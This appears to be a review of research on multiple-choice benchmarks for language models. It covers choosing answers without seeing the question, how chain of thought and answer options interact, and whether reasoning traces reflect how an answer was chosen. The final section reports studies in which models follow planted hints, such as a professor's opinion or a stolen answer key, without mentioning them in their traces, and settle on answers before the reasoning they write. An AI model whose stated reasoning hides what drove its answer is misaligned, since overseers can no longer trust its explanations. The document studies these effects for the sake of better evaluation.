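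OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, chose the correct option for 51.5% of the remaining questions without seeing them, even though the exam had appeared clean when tested with Haiku.

### Recognition or a favourite letter?

A model with a position bias can score above chance on a choices-only test without recognising the correct option. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculates the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone. For each letter, he multiplies the share of the model's answers that used it by the share of questions where it is correct, then adds the four products. The excess is the model's actual score minus this sum.

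| Model | Accuracy without the question | Expected from letter habits | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

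Of the 18 models not used in the filtering, only the first four in the table had an excess of more than about three points.

A second method removes letter habits by design. For 400 of the filtered questions, Ovcharov ran the choices-only test four times, with the key at A, B, C and D in turn. Suppose a model pays no attention to what the options say and picks the letters with probabilities q(A), q(B), q(C) and q(D). When the key is at A, it will be right with probability q(A), and the same holds for the other letters. The four accuracies must then add up to

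q(A) + q(B) + q(C) + q(D) = 1

so their average is exactly 25%, however strongly the model prefers one letter. An average above 25% means that the model is responding to the content of the options.

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9–30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5–38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1–54.2% |

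Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias, scoring 12.2% when the correct option was A and 65.0% when it was D. Its average was still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so it was also recognising some of the answers. GPT-5.6 recognised far more and had little position bias. Shuffling the options, the usual remedy for position bias, therefore does not stop a model from recognising the correct one.

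The exam was public before most of these models finished training, so they may have memorised it. Ovcharov hid one distractor per question and asked three models to reproduce it, since nobody could derive an examiner's invented wrong answer from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word on 8.6% of the questions he analysed and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, which suggests some exposure to the exam. But without the stem, neither model did better on the questions whose distractors it could reproduce than on the others. The comparison is imprecise, and GPT-5.6 was not among the three models, so memorisation may still explain part of the largest excess.

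### Reasoning without a question

GPT-5.6 always reasons before it answers, which might explain its lead. Ovcharov could not switch its reasoning off, so he tried adding reasoning to other models. Asking Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step raised its choices-only accuracy from 34.3% to 38.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. With the same instruction, Nova Pro still did no better than random guessing. Neither did DeepSeek R1, which reasons by default and wrote over 1,300 tokens per question.

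He concludes that reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for picking the correct option without seeing the question. This is well supported, but reasoning may still help a model that can already recognise some answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored six points higher at its default reasoning setting than at the low setting used in the table, a statistically significant difference. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* found that reasoning significantly improved choices-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question.

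### Options that give nothing away

Ovcharov ran the same test on 1,655 four-option questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when they saw only the options, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. When they also saw the questions, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%, so a lack of legal knowledge does not explain the low scores.

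The difference lies in how the options are worded. A LEXam stem lists several numbered statements, and each option, at most 33 characters long, only refers to them, as in "i and iii". Without the stem, a reader has no legal claim to recognise. In the Ukrainian exam, each option is usually a claim about the law that a reader can judge by itself.

References of this kind could still give hints about the answer in principle. If statement i appears in three of the four options, a test-taker might suspect that it is true. The two models evidently gained nothing from such patterns in LEXam. The explanation rests on a comparison of only two exams, but it fits the way the test works, and it involves a factor that question writers can control.

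### More distractors, filtering and rewriting

Adding distractors lowers the score expected from random guessing, but it does not make the correct option harder to recognise. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 39% on MMLU, despite MMLU-Pro's extra options. GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the extra options, which may have given them a recognisable style.

The additions also caused other problems. *BenchMarker*'s automated audit found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The key is "zero", but an added distractor, "does not change", means the same thing. Questions like this lower scores without testing any more knowledge.

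TruthfulQA's makers instead released a version with only one wrong option per question, after Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the four-option version. The classifier's 83% score was on this two-option version.

Filtering works better against the model that does the filtering than against other models. GoldenSwag is a filtered subset of HellaSwag. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

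Ovcharov's figures show that his filter partly transferred to other models, although he describes it as failing to transfer. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% without the stems on a sample of the rejected questions. Weighting the rejected and remaining questions by their numbers gives it a choices-only accuracy of about 60% on the whole exam. Filtering lowered that to 51.5%, which removed about a quarter of its advantage over chance. By the same calculation, Sonnet 4.6 fell from 45% to 32% and lost about two-thirds of its advantage. Filtering with Haiku removed many questions that other models could also answer from the choices alone, but it could not catch those that only a stronger model could answer that way.

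The filter may also distort comparisons between models. Haiku's preferred option tends to be wrong on the remaining questions, so models with similar preferences may be at a disadvantage. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test. He has not tried this, and it could not prevent a model stronger than all of them from finding the correct option without seeing the question.

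Ovcharov's attempts at rewriting the questions had mixed results. In one, he replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions from the same area of law, so that every option was a true statement of law. Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its accuracy with the question fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Ovcharov calls the result useless because a test-taker could exploit the below-chance score by avoiding Sonnet's choices. But Sonnet's choice was wrong 83.2% of the time, so picking at random among the other three options would score only 83.2% / 3 = 27.7%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. A trained classifier might do better, but he did not test one. On this evidence, the rewritten questions look like an improvement on the originals.

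Having a model write the distractors looks riskier. Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 questions and then tried to answer them seeing only the answer options. It got 38.1% right, compared with 27.4% when the distractors were human-written, though the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Repairing faulty questions in general is no easier to automate. In *BenchMarker*, GPT-5.2 rewrote TruthfulQA questions to remove writing errors and introduced new errors in 56% of them.

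Careful manual editing can fix individual questions. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* describes a question about which item best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle instead.

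In their critique of the multiple-choice format, Balepur and colleagues recommend producing the correct and incorrect options by the same process, which should avoid the differences in style found in HellaSwag. They also suggest deducting points for wrong answers, which removes the reward for random guessing but not for identifying the correct option from the options alone. With four options and a penalty of one third of a point, random guessing scores zero on average, but a model that finds the correct option half the time without the question still averages 0.5 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.33 points per question.

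Paired questions with the same options but different answers offer a stronger guarantee, because any method that ignores the question will average no better than chance. But they are hard to produce. Balepur and Rudinger got only 820 from 7,611 questions, and had to cut the options to two. If an existing benchmark keeps its options, an evaluator can publish each model's choices-only accuracy beside its ordinary score, with the effect of any preference for particular answer letters subtracted. This has to be repeated for every new model, because one model can score far higher than another, as GPT-5.6 did with 51.5% against Haiku's 20.4%.

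## How does reasoning before the answer change the score?

A chain of thought can help a model solve the problem directly or test the options it is given. Suppose a test asks for the positive solution of x² + x = 3.75 and offers 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1. A model can apply the quadratic formula and get 1.5. It can also try the options in turn, finding that 1.2 gives 2.64 and 1.5 gives the required 3.75. Both methods take several written steps and earn the same point, but the second depends on having the options.

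### Which questions benefit

In early studies, reasoning before the answer helped mainly with mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracing paths through a graph, by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

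They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Chain of thought made little or no difference on ARC, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande, which are multiple-choice tests of school science or everyday knowledge. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Further tests suggested that chain of thought helps mainly with carrying out a calculation, and less with deciding which calculation to do.

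Sprague and colleagues also concluded that the answer format has little influence on where chain of thought helps, because chain of thought brought little or no gain on two free-form datasets. Neither dataset was a multiple-choice test with the options removed, so the comparison does not show how much of any gain on MMLU came from using the options.

These results are for ordinary models prompted to reason. More recent models can benefit outside mathematics too. On 400 questions from the Ukrainian judicial exam, Ovcharov found that an instruction to reason step by step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 73.8% to 80.5%. Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at 57.8%, but it already wrote a paragraph of justification when told to reply with one letter, so the instruction changed its behavior less.

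Reasoning raised Sonnet's score by 6.7 points with the question and by 4.5 points on the choices-only test. These gains are too similar to establish Ovcharov's inference that reasoning helps when there is a question to reason about. Ovcharov bases that inference on the fact that the smaller gain could be due to chance.

Nova Pro's behaviour is common. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off reasoning mode in five models, set it to the minimum in a sixth, and checked whether the models still wrote out explicit steps of inference before answering. Another model classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 98.8% of a sample. With reasoning mode off, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions still contained explicit inference. Telling the models to answer directly without any reasoning cut this to 5%. Comparing scores with reasoning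 mode on and off can therefore understate what reasoning contributes, particularly in science and mathematics, where the models were most likely to reason anyway.

For four of the models, Lei and colleagues went further and started the response themselves with "The answer is", so that the model had to commit before it could write any steps. The average scores were:

| Condition | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice | Free-form mathematics |
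|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Also told to answer directly | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Response begins with the answer | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

Formatting failures explain part of the result in the last row. Almost 12% of the multiple-choice responses had no usable first answer, nearly all of them from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figure for the mathematics questions was 6%, far too small to explain a fall of 51 points. Models evidently need written steps much more for free-form mathematics than for multiple choice, but the multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and covered many subjects besides mathematics. The table can't show whether the answer options or the subject matter caused the difference.

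### Reasoning with and without the options

To isolate the effect of the answer options, an evaluator has to ask the same model the same questions with and without them. Raman and colleagues did this for 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several tests of mathematics, programming and economics. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 3B to OpenAI's o3, and 11 were reasoning models.

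Some of the benchmarks were originally multiple-choice. Their free-form versions leave out questions that refer to the options, such as those containing "which of the following", and questions that stop mid-sentence. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Other benchmarks were originally free-form, and most of the wrong options added to them came from mistakes that 60 open models had made on the questions. An automatic grader marked the free-form answers, so the comparison covers only questions whose reference answers the grader could process.

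A model should do better with options even if it ignores what they say, because it can guess. Raman and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of guessing and call the remainder exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Here A_MC is the model's accuracy when it sees the options before reasoning, A_FT is its accuracy when it reasons and answers without them, and k is the number of options. If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without any,

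E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20

The blind-guessing formula gives the same result. A model that can produce 60% of the answers and guesses on the other 40% should score 60% + 10% = 70%. It scores 90%, so the options helped it answer another 20 of every 100 questions correctly.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. The exception must be o3, which scored 77.3% without options and so could gain at most 23 points. (OpenAI has not published its size.) Nearly every model still did better with options after scores were adjusted for guessing, and reasoning models generally had the highest values of E.

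Among reasoning models, the smaller ones mostly had the highest E values, and the top three all had under 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect. Nearly all reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so those that did worse without them had larger gaps. Even with a perfect multiple-choice score on four-option questions, o3 could not have had an E above 0.75 − 0.773 × 0.75 = 0.17. A strong model may therefore have a low E only because there were few questions left on which the options could help.

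A model can use the options simply by working out an answer, finding that it isn't listed and choosing the nearest one. Raman and colleagues checked the questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. For reasoning models, the correct option was the one closest to the model's wrong free-form answer in only about 23% of these cases, compared with 59–86% for three Gemma models, which are not reasoning models. Reasoning models must usually benefit from the options in some other way, perhaps by testing each one, as in the equation above, or by noticing from the list that they have misread the question.

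"Exploitation" is a loaded name for this. Testing the options is a legitimate way to take an exam, and a user who has four candidates to choose from would want a model to do it. But Raman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple choice. For other tasks, the free-form score is closer to how well the model would do.

### Could strict grading explain the gap?

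E also rises if the grader rejects correct free-form answers. The model loses those points only in the free-form condition, since with options it just has to give a letter.

The grading code that Raman and colleagues published rounds the reference answer to the number of decimal places in the model's answer and requires an exact match. If the reference answer is 3.14, the grader accepts 3.1 but rejects the more precise 3.1416. It also rejects 3, apparently by accident, because the code converts 3 to 3.0, counts one decimal place and compares it with 3.1. If it had seen the options, a model that had calculated any of these numbers would probably have chosen 3.14 and got the point.

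Grading errors could account for the whole effect if the grader rejected enough correct answers. In the example with scores of 90% and 60%, E would be zero if the model's true free-form accuracy were (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75 = 86.7%. The grader would then have rejected 31% of the model's correct answers, which is a lot even for a strict program. If o3 scored 95% with options, the grader would have to reject only 17% of its correct free-form answers.

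The closest-option check limits how much of the gap rounding can explain. If the grader rejected a correct answer over rounding, such as 3.1416, that answer would nearly always be closest to the correct option and so be counted in the 23%. That leaves about three-quarters of the reasoning models' gains for other explanations. The argument doesn't cover answers in words, or questions that have several good answers once the options are removed. Human graders could catch both.

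A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Lei and colleagues took MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions with numerical answers and rewrote them without options. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 77.8% with the options and 52.6% without them. It wrote out its reasoning in 87% of responses with options and 90% without, so the drop did not come from reasoning less often. By the formula above, E would be 0.13 if all the questions had four options and 0.20 if all had ten. Here too, the free-form score may be somewhat too low, because the model had a limit of 1,024 tokens per response and may not have finished longer calculations.

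Strict grading probably inflates the gap that Raman and colleagues report, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The direction of the effect is better established than any particular value of E.

### Taking away the correct option

If a model solves the problem first and then looks for its answer in the list, it should notice when the answer is missing. Raman and colleagues tested this by replacing one option in each question with "No other option is correct". This new option replaced the correct answer in one of every k questions, which made it the right choice (a none-of-the-others substitution), and replaced a distractor in the rest.

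They first tried this on the choices-only test. Reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than non-reasoning models with the ordinary options, but only 5.3 points higher with the new option. Their lead may have shrunk because they chose the new option too often, rather than because the substitution removed many of the clues. They chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct in only about 25% of cases, and their chains of thought often mentioned the possibility of a trick question. If their choices of the new option were no better than guesses, only the other 44% of their answers could benefit from clues, which alone would shrink a 12.6-point lead to about 5.5 points.

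In another test, reasoning models first worked on the question without options and then saw a list that included the new option. They scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they saw the question and the ordinary options together, and smaller models' scores fell the most. Raman and colleagues checked whether models simply chose the new option too readily, and found that the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did not. It chose the new option on 58% of the questions where that option was correct and on only 6% of those where it was wrong.

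They write that most reasoning models followed this pattern, but their detailed results are more mixed. QwQ-32B chose the new option on 36% of the questions where that option was correct and 37% of those where it was wrong, so its choice did not depend on whether the answer was missing. Two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models chose the new option on only 12–14% of the questions where it was correct.

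Even DeepSeek-R1 picked a wrong option on 42% of the questions where "No other option is correct" had replaced the correct answer. It may have been relying on the right answer being in the list, or it may have reached a wrong answer that matched one of the remaining options. The replacement can also reward errors, because a model that calculates a wrong number and doesn't find it in the list can choose "No other option is correct" and get the point. The drop in score therefore suggests that models use the correct option when it is there, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

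### Reasoning first, options afterwards

Raman and colleagues recommend separating reasoning from selection. In their two-stage protocol, the model first sees only the question and writes a chain of thought with an answer. The evaluator then adds the options, and the model has to reply with a single letter, so the evaluator does not need to grade free-form text. The model can still guess or match its answer to the nearest option, but it has no room to test the options one by one.

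The protocol also provides another check on the effect of strict grading. Raman and colleagues counted a question as solved if the model got it right in either stage, so an answer that the free-form grader wrongly rejected could still earn credit in the second. They then compared this combined score with the ordinary multiple-choice score, after subtracting from the latter what the model could achieve from the options alone:

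remaining exploitation = (A_MC − choices-only accuracy) − (combined accuracy − 1/k)

Suppose a model scores 90% on the ordinary four-option test, 35% on the choices-only test and 70% on the combined measure. The result is (0.90 − 0.35) − (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.10, so recognising options on their own and solving the problem beforehand leave ten points unexplained. All but one of the models in this comparison had a positive value, which is good evidence that models use the options together with the question, for example to check a calculation.

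Some models reached the correct answer in the first stage but picked the wrong letter when matching it to an option in the second. The reported rate of this error was under 1% for Llama-3-8B but 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, a much stronger model. A model that can solve a problem should be able to find its own answer in a short list, so the high rate probably reflects a problem with the second prompt or with reading a single token. The combined score corrects the error only when the free-form grader had accepted the answer.

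The protocol has a more basic limit for reasoning models, which write a new chain of thought in the second stage too. They can see the options by then, so they can restart the problem and test each option. In the study, reasoning models scored higher under this protocol than on the ordinary test when a correct answer in either stage earned the point. Raman and colleagues could enforce a one-letter second stage only for the Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode they could switch off between stages. These models still exploited the options more than any non-reasoning model did.

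With some current models, such as GPT-5.6, an evaluator can hide the options and grade the free-form answer, but can't make the model choose a letter without reasoning again.

### When options or reasoning lower the score

Options can also lead a reasoning model astray. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Their hardest benchmark, HiToM, has stories in which people move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The questions ask where the object is, where one person thinks it is, or where one person thinks another thinks it is, with up to four levels of belief. Removing the options, 15 of them in the published example, had these effects:

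| Model | With options | Without options | E for 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.1% | 62.9% | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 55.7% | 51.0% | +0.01 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models stopped following the story and instead looked for ways to justify one option or another. They give an example of a chain of thought that does this, although a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

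They did not rule out a simpler explanation, that many of DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM may be responses that were cut off before the model gave an answer. Their standard settings limited each response to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and the errors cluster at that length. A list of 15 containers gives a model more to discuss before it finishes.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score with options rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, above its score without options. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that too much thinking harms social reasoning, but a forced stop also guarantees an answer. A run with a much higher limit would separate the two explanations, but they do not report one.

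In a version of the two-stage protocol, the model sees the options only after its reasoning ends. Scores rose with this version on HiToM but not on two other theory-of-mind benchmarks. The procedure also cut off reasoning once the model had used the word "wait" a few times. This cutoff alone had raised Qwen3-8B's HiToM score from 48.1% to 55.7%, so the gain on HiToM may not come only from hiding the options.

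The failures on the other two benchmarks show another limit of two-stage testing, which works only if a question has one answer that a model can reach without seeing the options. One question asks why a girl smiles at her friend on a playground. The model answered that the smile might be a signal to go to the park together, a reasonable guess that was not among the options. For a question like this, the options are part of the question because a model needs them to know which kinds of explanation to consider.

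Chain of thought itself appeared to lower a model's score in a medical study. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The model scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% with a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, 750 answers changed from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right, a difference far too large to be chance.

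They attribute the loss to overthinking, and describe responses that identify the right treatment and then argue themselves into a wrong one. However, they limited responses to 256 tokens, and their program recorded the first valid letter it found as the answer. A model that discusses the options in order will often begin with "A)". In one of their examples, the response starts with option A, calls it rare in children, moves on to option B and breaks off at the token limit, and the recorded answer is A.

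The distribution of answers also fits this explanation. The correct answer was A on 32.2% of the questions, but MedGemma's recorded answer was A on 45.9% of them when it answered directly and on 52.3% when it reasoned first. A program that accepts the first letter will find one in almost any response that discusses the options, so it is little reassurance that, as Sadanandan and Behzadan point out, their program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of the chain-of-thought responses.

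Even in this setup, chain of thought raised MedGemma's accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8% when the prompt included three solved examples. First-token scoring gave the best result, 51.8%. The study shows that a short limit and a crude extraction rule can make reasoning look harmful, but it is weak evidence that reasoning made the model worse at medicine.

Distractors may still mislead a model that has enough room to reason. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested models on visual pattern puzzles, some of them converted to text. Switching reasoning off significantly raised scores on text puzzles with eight options, and the study suggests that long chains of thought gave the distractors more chance to confuse the models. Switching it off had mixed effects when models had to produce the answer themselves. This fits that explanation, but a significant result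 in one format and a mixed one in the other do not establish that the effect of reasoning differs between the formats.

An evaluator can at least check whether the token limit is affecting a score by raising it. When Ovcharov doubled DeepSeek R1's limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens on his choices-only test, the share of responses with no readable answer fell from 18.0% to 1.5%. He excluded unreadable responses from the accuracy calculation, so the model's accuracy stayed close to chance. If he had counted them as wrong, the shorter limit would have lowered the model's score from about 25% to 21%.

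## Do reasoning traces show how the option was chosen?

A model can reach the correct letter by working out the answer, ruling out the other options or guessing. Its reasoning trace, the chain of thought it writes for a question, can show which of these it did only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer.

### Strategies in choices-only traces

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), Balepur and colleagues used traces to study how models choose on the choices-only test. Reasoning helped on this test in only 15 of 36 cases. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high lengthened its traces but improved its accuracy on the test only slightly.

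One of the researchers read 180 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B on ARC questions and identified five strategies. A trace could contain several strategies. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | "Need energy to survive" stands out as universally true |
| Ruling out options | An option is wrong because spiders eat insects, not grass |
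| Noticing patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

In another example, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource and aluminium the only metal. It rated a question about renewable resources as more likely than one about metals, and chose trees.

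On ARC, the odds of a correct choice were about half as high when the trace contained a shallow cue. On MMLU, no strategy predicted whether the choice was correct.

Balepur and colleagues also compared the questions that models guessed with the real ones. On ARC, the two matched in 83% of cases where the model chose correctly and 9% of cases where it chose wrongly. This gap could arise whether models guess the question first and use it to choose, or choose first and then make up a question to suit. Suppose a model picks trees for a shallow reason and then invents a question. The invented question will often resemble the real one if trees is correct, but rarely if trees is wrong.

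### Is choosing without the question a flaw?

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly from the choices alone is often not a problem. Apart from shallow cues, the strategies they found draw on skills that the test is meant to measure, or on more demanding ones. Students with partial knowledge also make informed guesses this way. When the models could see the question, they usually mentioned shallow cues only after solving it, for example by remarking that some of the speeds offered for a turtle were too fast. A high choices-only score is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark or a model is flawed.

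The argument against these skills is that they differ from the ability the test names. A physics score, for example, is supposed to show how well a model answers physics questions, not how well it guesses what an examiner probably asked. Ovcharov therefore treats success from the options alone as a leak in the test.

Choosing the correct option can be weak evidence of reasoning even when the model sees the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CommonsenseQA question that asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be "where the people were". The correct answer is "populated areas", and the association between the two phrases is enough to find it.

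Balepur and colleagues' argument is weaker as a guide to interpreting scores. Knowing that trees are renewable is real knowledge, but a model gets the same point for it as for answering the question. The argument works better as a reason to keep some of the questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Deciding which ones to keep would require knowing how the model chose, which its traces show only if they are faithful.

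### Do traces mention what swayed the answer?

A common test of faithfulness is to plant a cue in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it when the answer changes. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this test, and in one version the correct answer in every solved example was A. According to the account in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), cues of this kind swayed models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the explanations never mentioned them.

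*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

These rates are low, but older models did worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When this changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The rate also depended on the cue. When a black square marked the correct option in the solved examples but an incorrect option in the test question, the three reasoning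 models acknowledged following it 17–35% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the models almost never cited that question in their traces as the reason for changing their answer.

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and graded differently.

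The choice of grader matters a great deal. Young graded the same traces with Claude Sonnet 4 and with a combination of keyword rules and a panel of three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
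| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword rules accepted any mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the trace relied on the professor's opinion. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh to first between the two graders, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from third to ninth, although Young writes that the models' relative rankings are stable.

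The hint most relevant to ordinary benchmarks only reordered the options to put the target answer in position A. Models switched to the target in 186 of about 6,000 runs, or 3%. Much of that could be chance or general sensitivity to the prompt, which Chua and Evans found to change 1–5% of answers.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, came closer to repeating Turpin's experiment. They gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three solved examples, all with B as the correct answer, followed by one of 100 medical questions. When B was wrong, the models chose it 1–2% of the time, no more than their ordinary error rates would produce. Examples whose answers are always B no longer seem to sway strong models on questions they can mostly answer.

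When the prompt directly named a wrong option as correct, the three models still chose it 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they write the explanation that a user sees. In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87% of traces but only 29% of final answers. The explanations that Afolabi and colleagues checked may therefore mention the hint less often than these two models' full traces do.

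### Choosing first and reasoning afterwards

A trace can mention everything relevant and still be misleading if the model had chosen an option before writing it. The trace would then be a rationalisation of that choice.

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, measured the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each answer letter when the prompt contained placeholders instead of a real question. They then compared these probabilities with how often the model chose each letter on MMLU. The probabilities accounted for 68% of the variation in these frequencies when the model answered directly, and 93% when it wrote a chain of thought first. Moore and colleagues attribute the increase to something like confirmation bias, in which the reasoning reinforces an early preference.

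Their remedy, APriCoT, has the model write a separate chain of thought about each option and then judge that option alone. This cut the 93% to 35% and raised accuracy from 35.6% to 42.8%.

The evidence for rationalisation is weak, however. The correlation was negative, so the model tended to avoid the letters to which it assigned the highest probability rather than confirm a preference for them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain this. They also limited each chain of thought to 100 tokens, which was often too few to reach a conclusion. APriCoT gives every option its own 100 tokens, so it may work only because it allows more reasoning. Buchanan and Foster likewise suggest that chains of thought may rationalise a position bias, but they did not test when the model made its choice.

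Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when models settle on an answer during a trace. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal states at each point in a trace. They also interrupted traces and made the model answer at once. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace up to the same point and name the answer the text indicated, if any.

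On MMLU, the probes and the interrupted models were often right from the beginning, well before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe gave its predicted answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and then improved at about the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, although there was still a gap for GPT-OSS.

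Part of the early gap comes from the design, because Gemini could decline to name an answer while the other two methods always had to pick one. But this was true on both benchmarks, so it can't explain why the gap was much larger on MMLU.

On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted B with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Anyone sorting traces by strategy would label this one as elimination, although the answer was predictable before the model had eliminated any options.

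Other traces did seem to record a change in the model's answer. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted the answer for an older version. A statement that the question concerned Python 3 appeared partway through the trace, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

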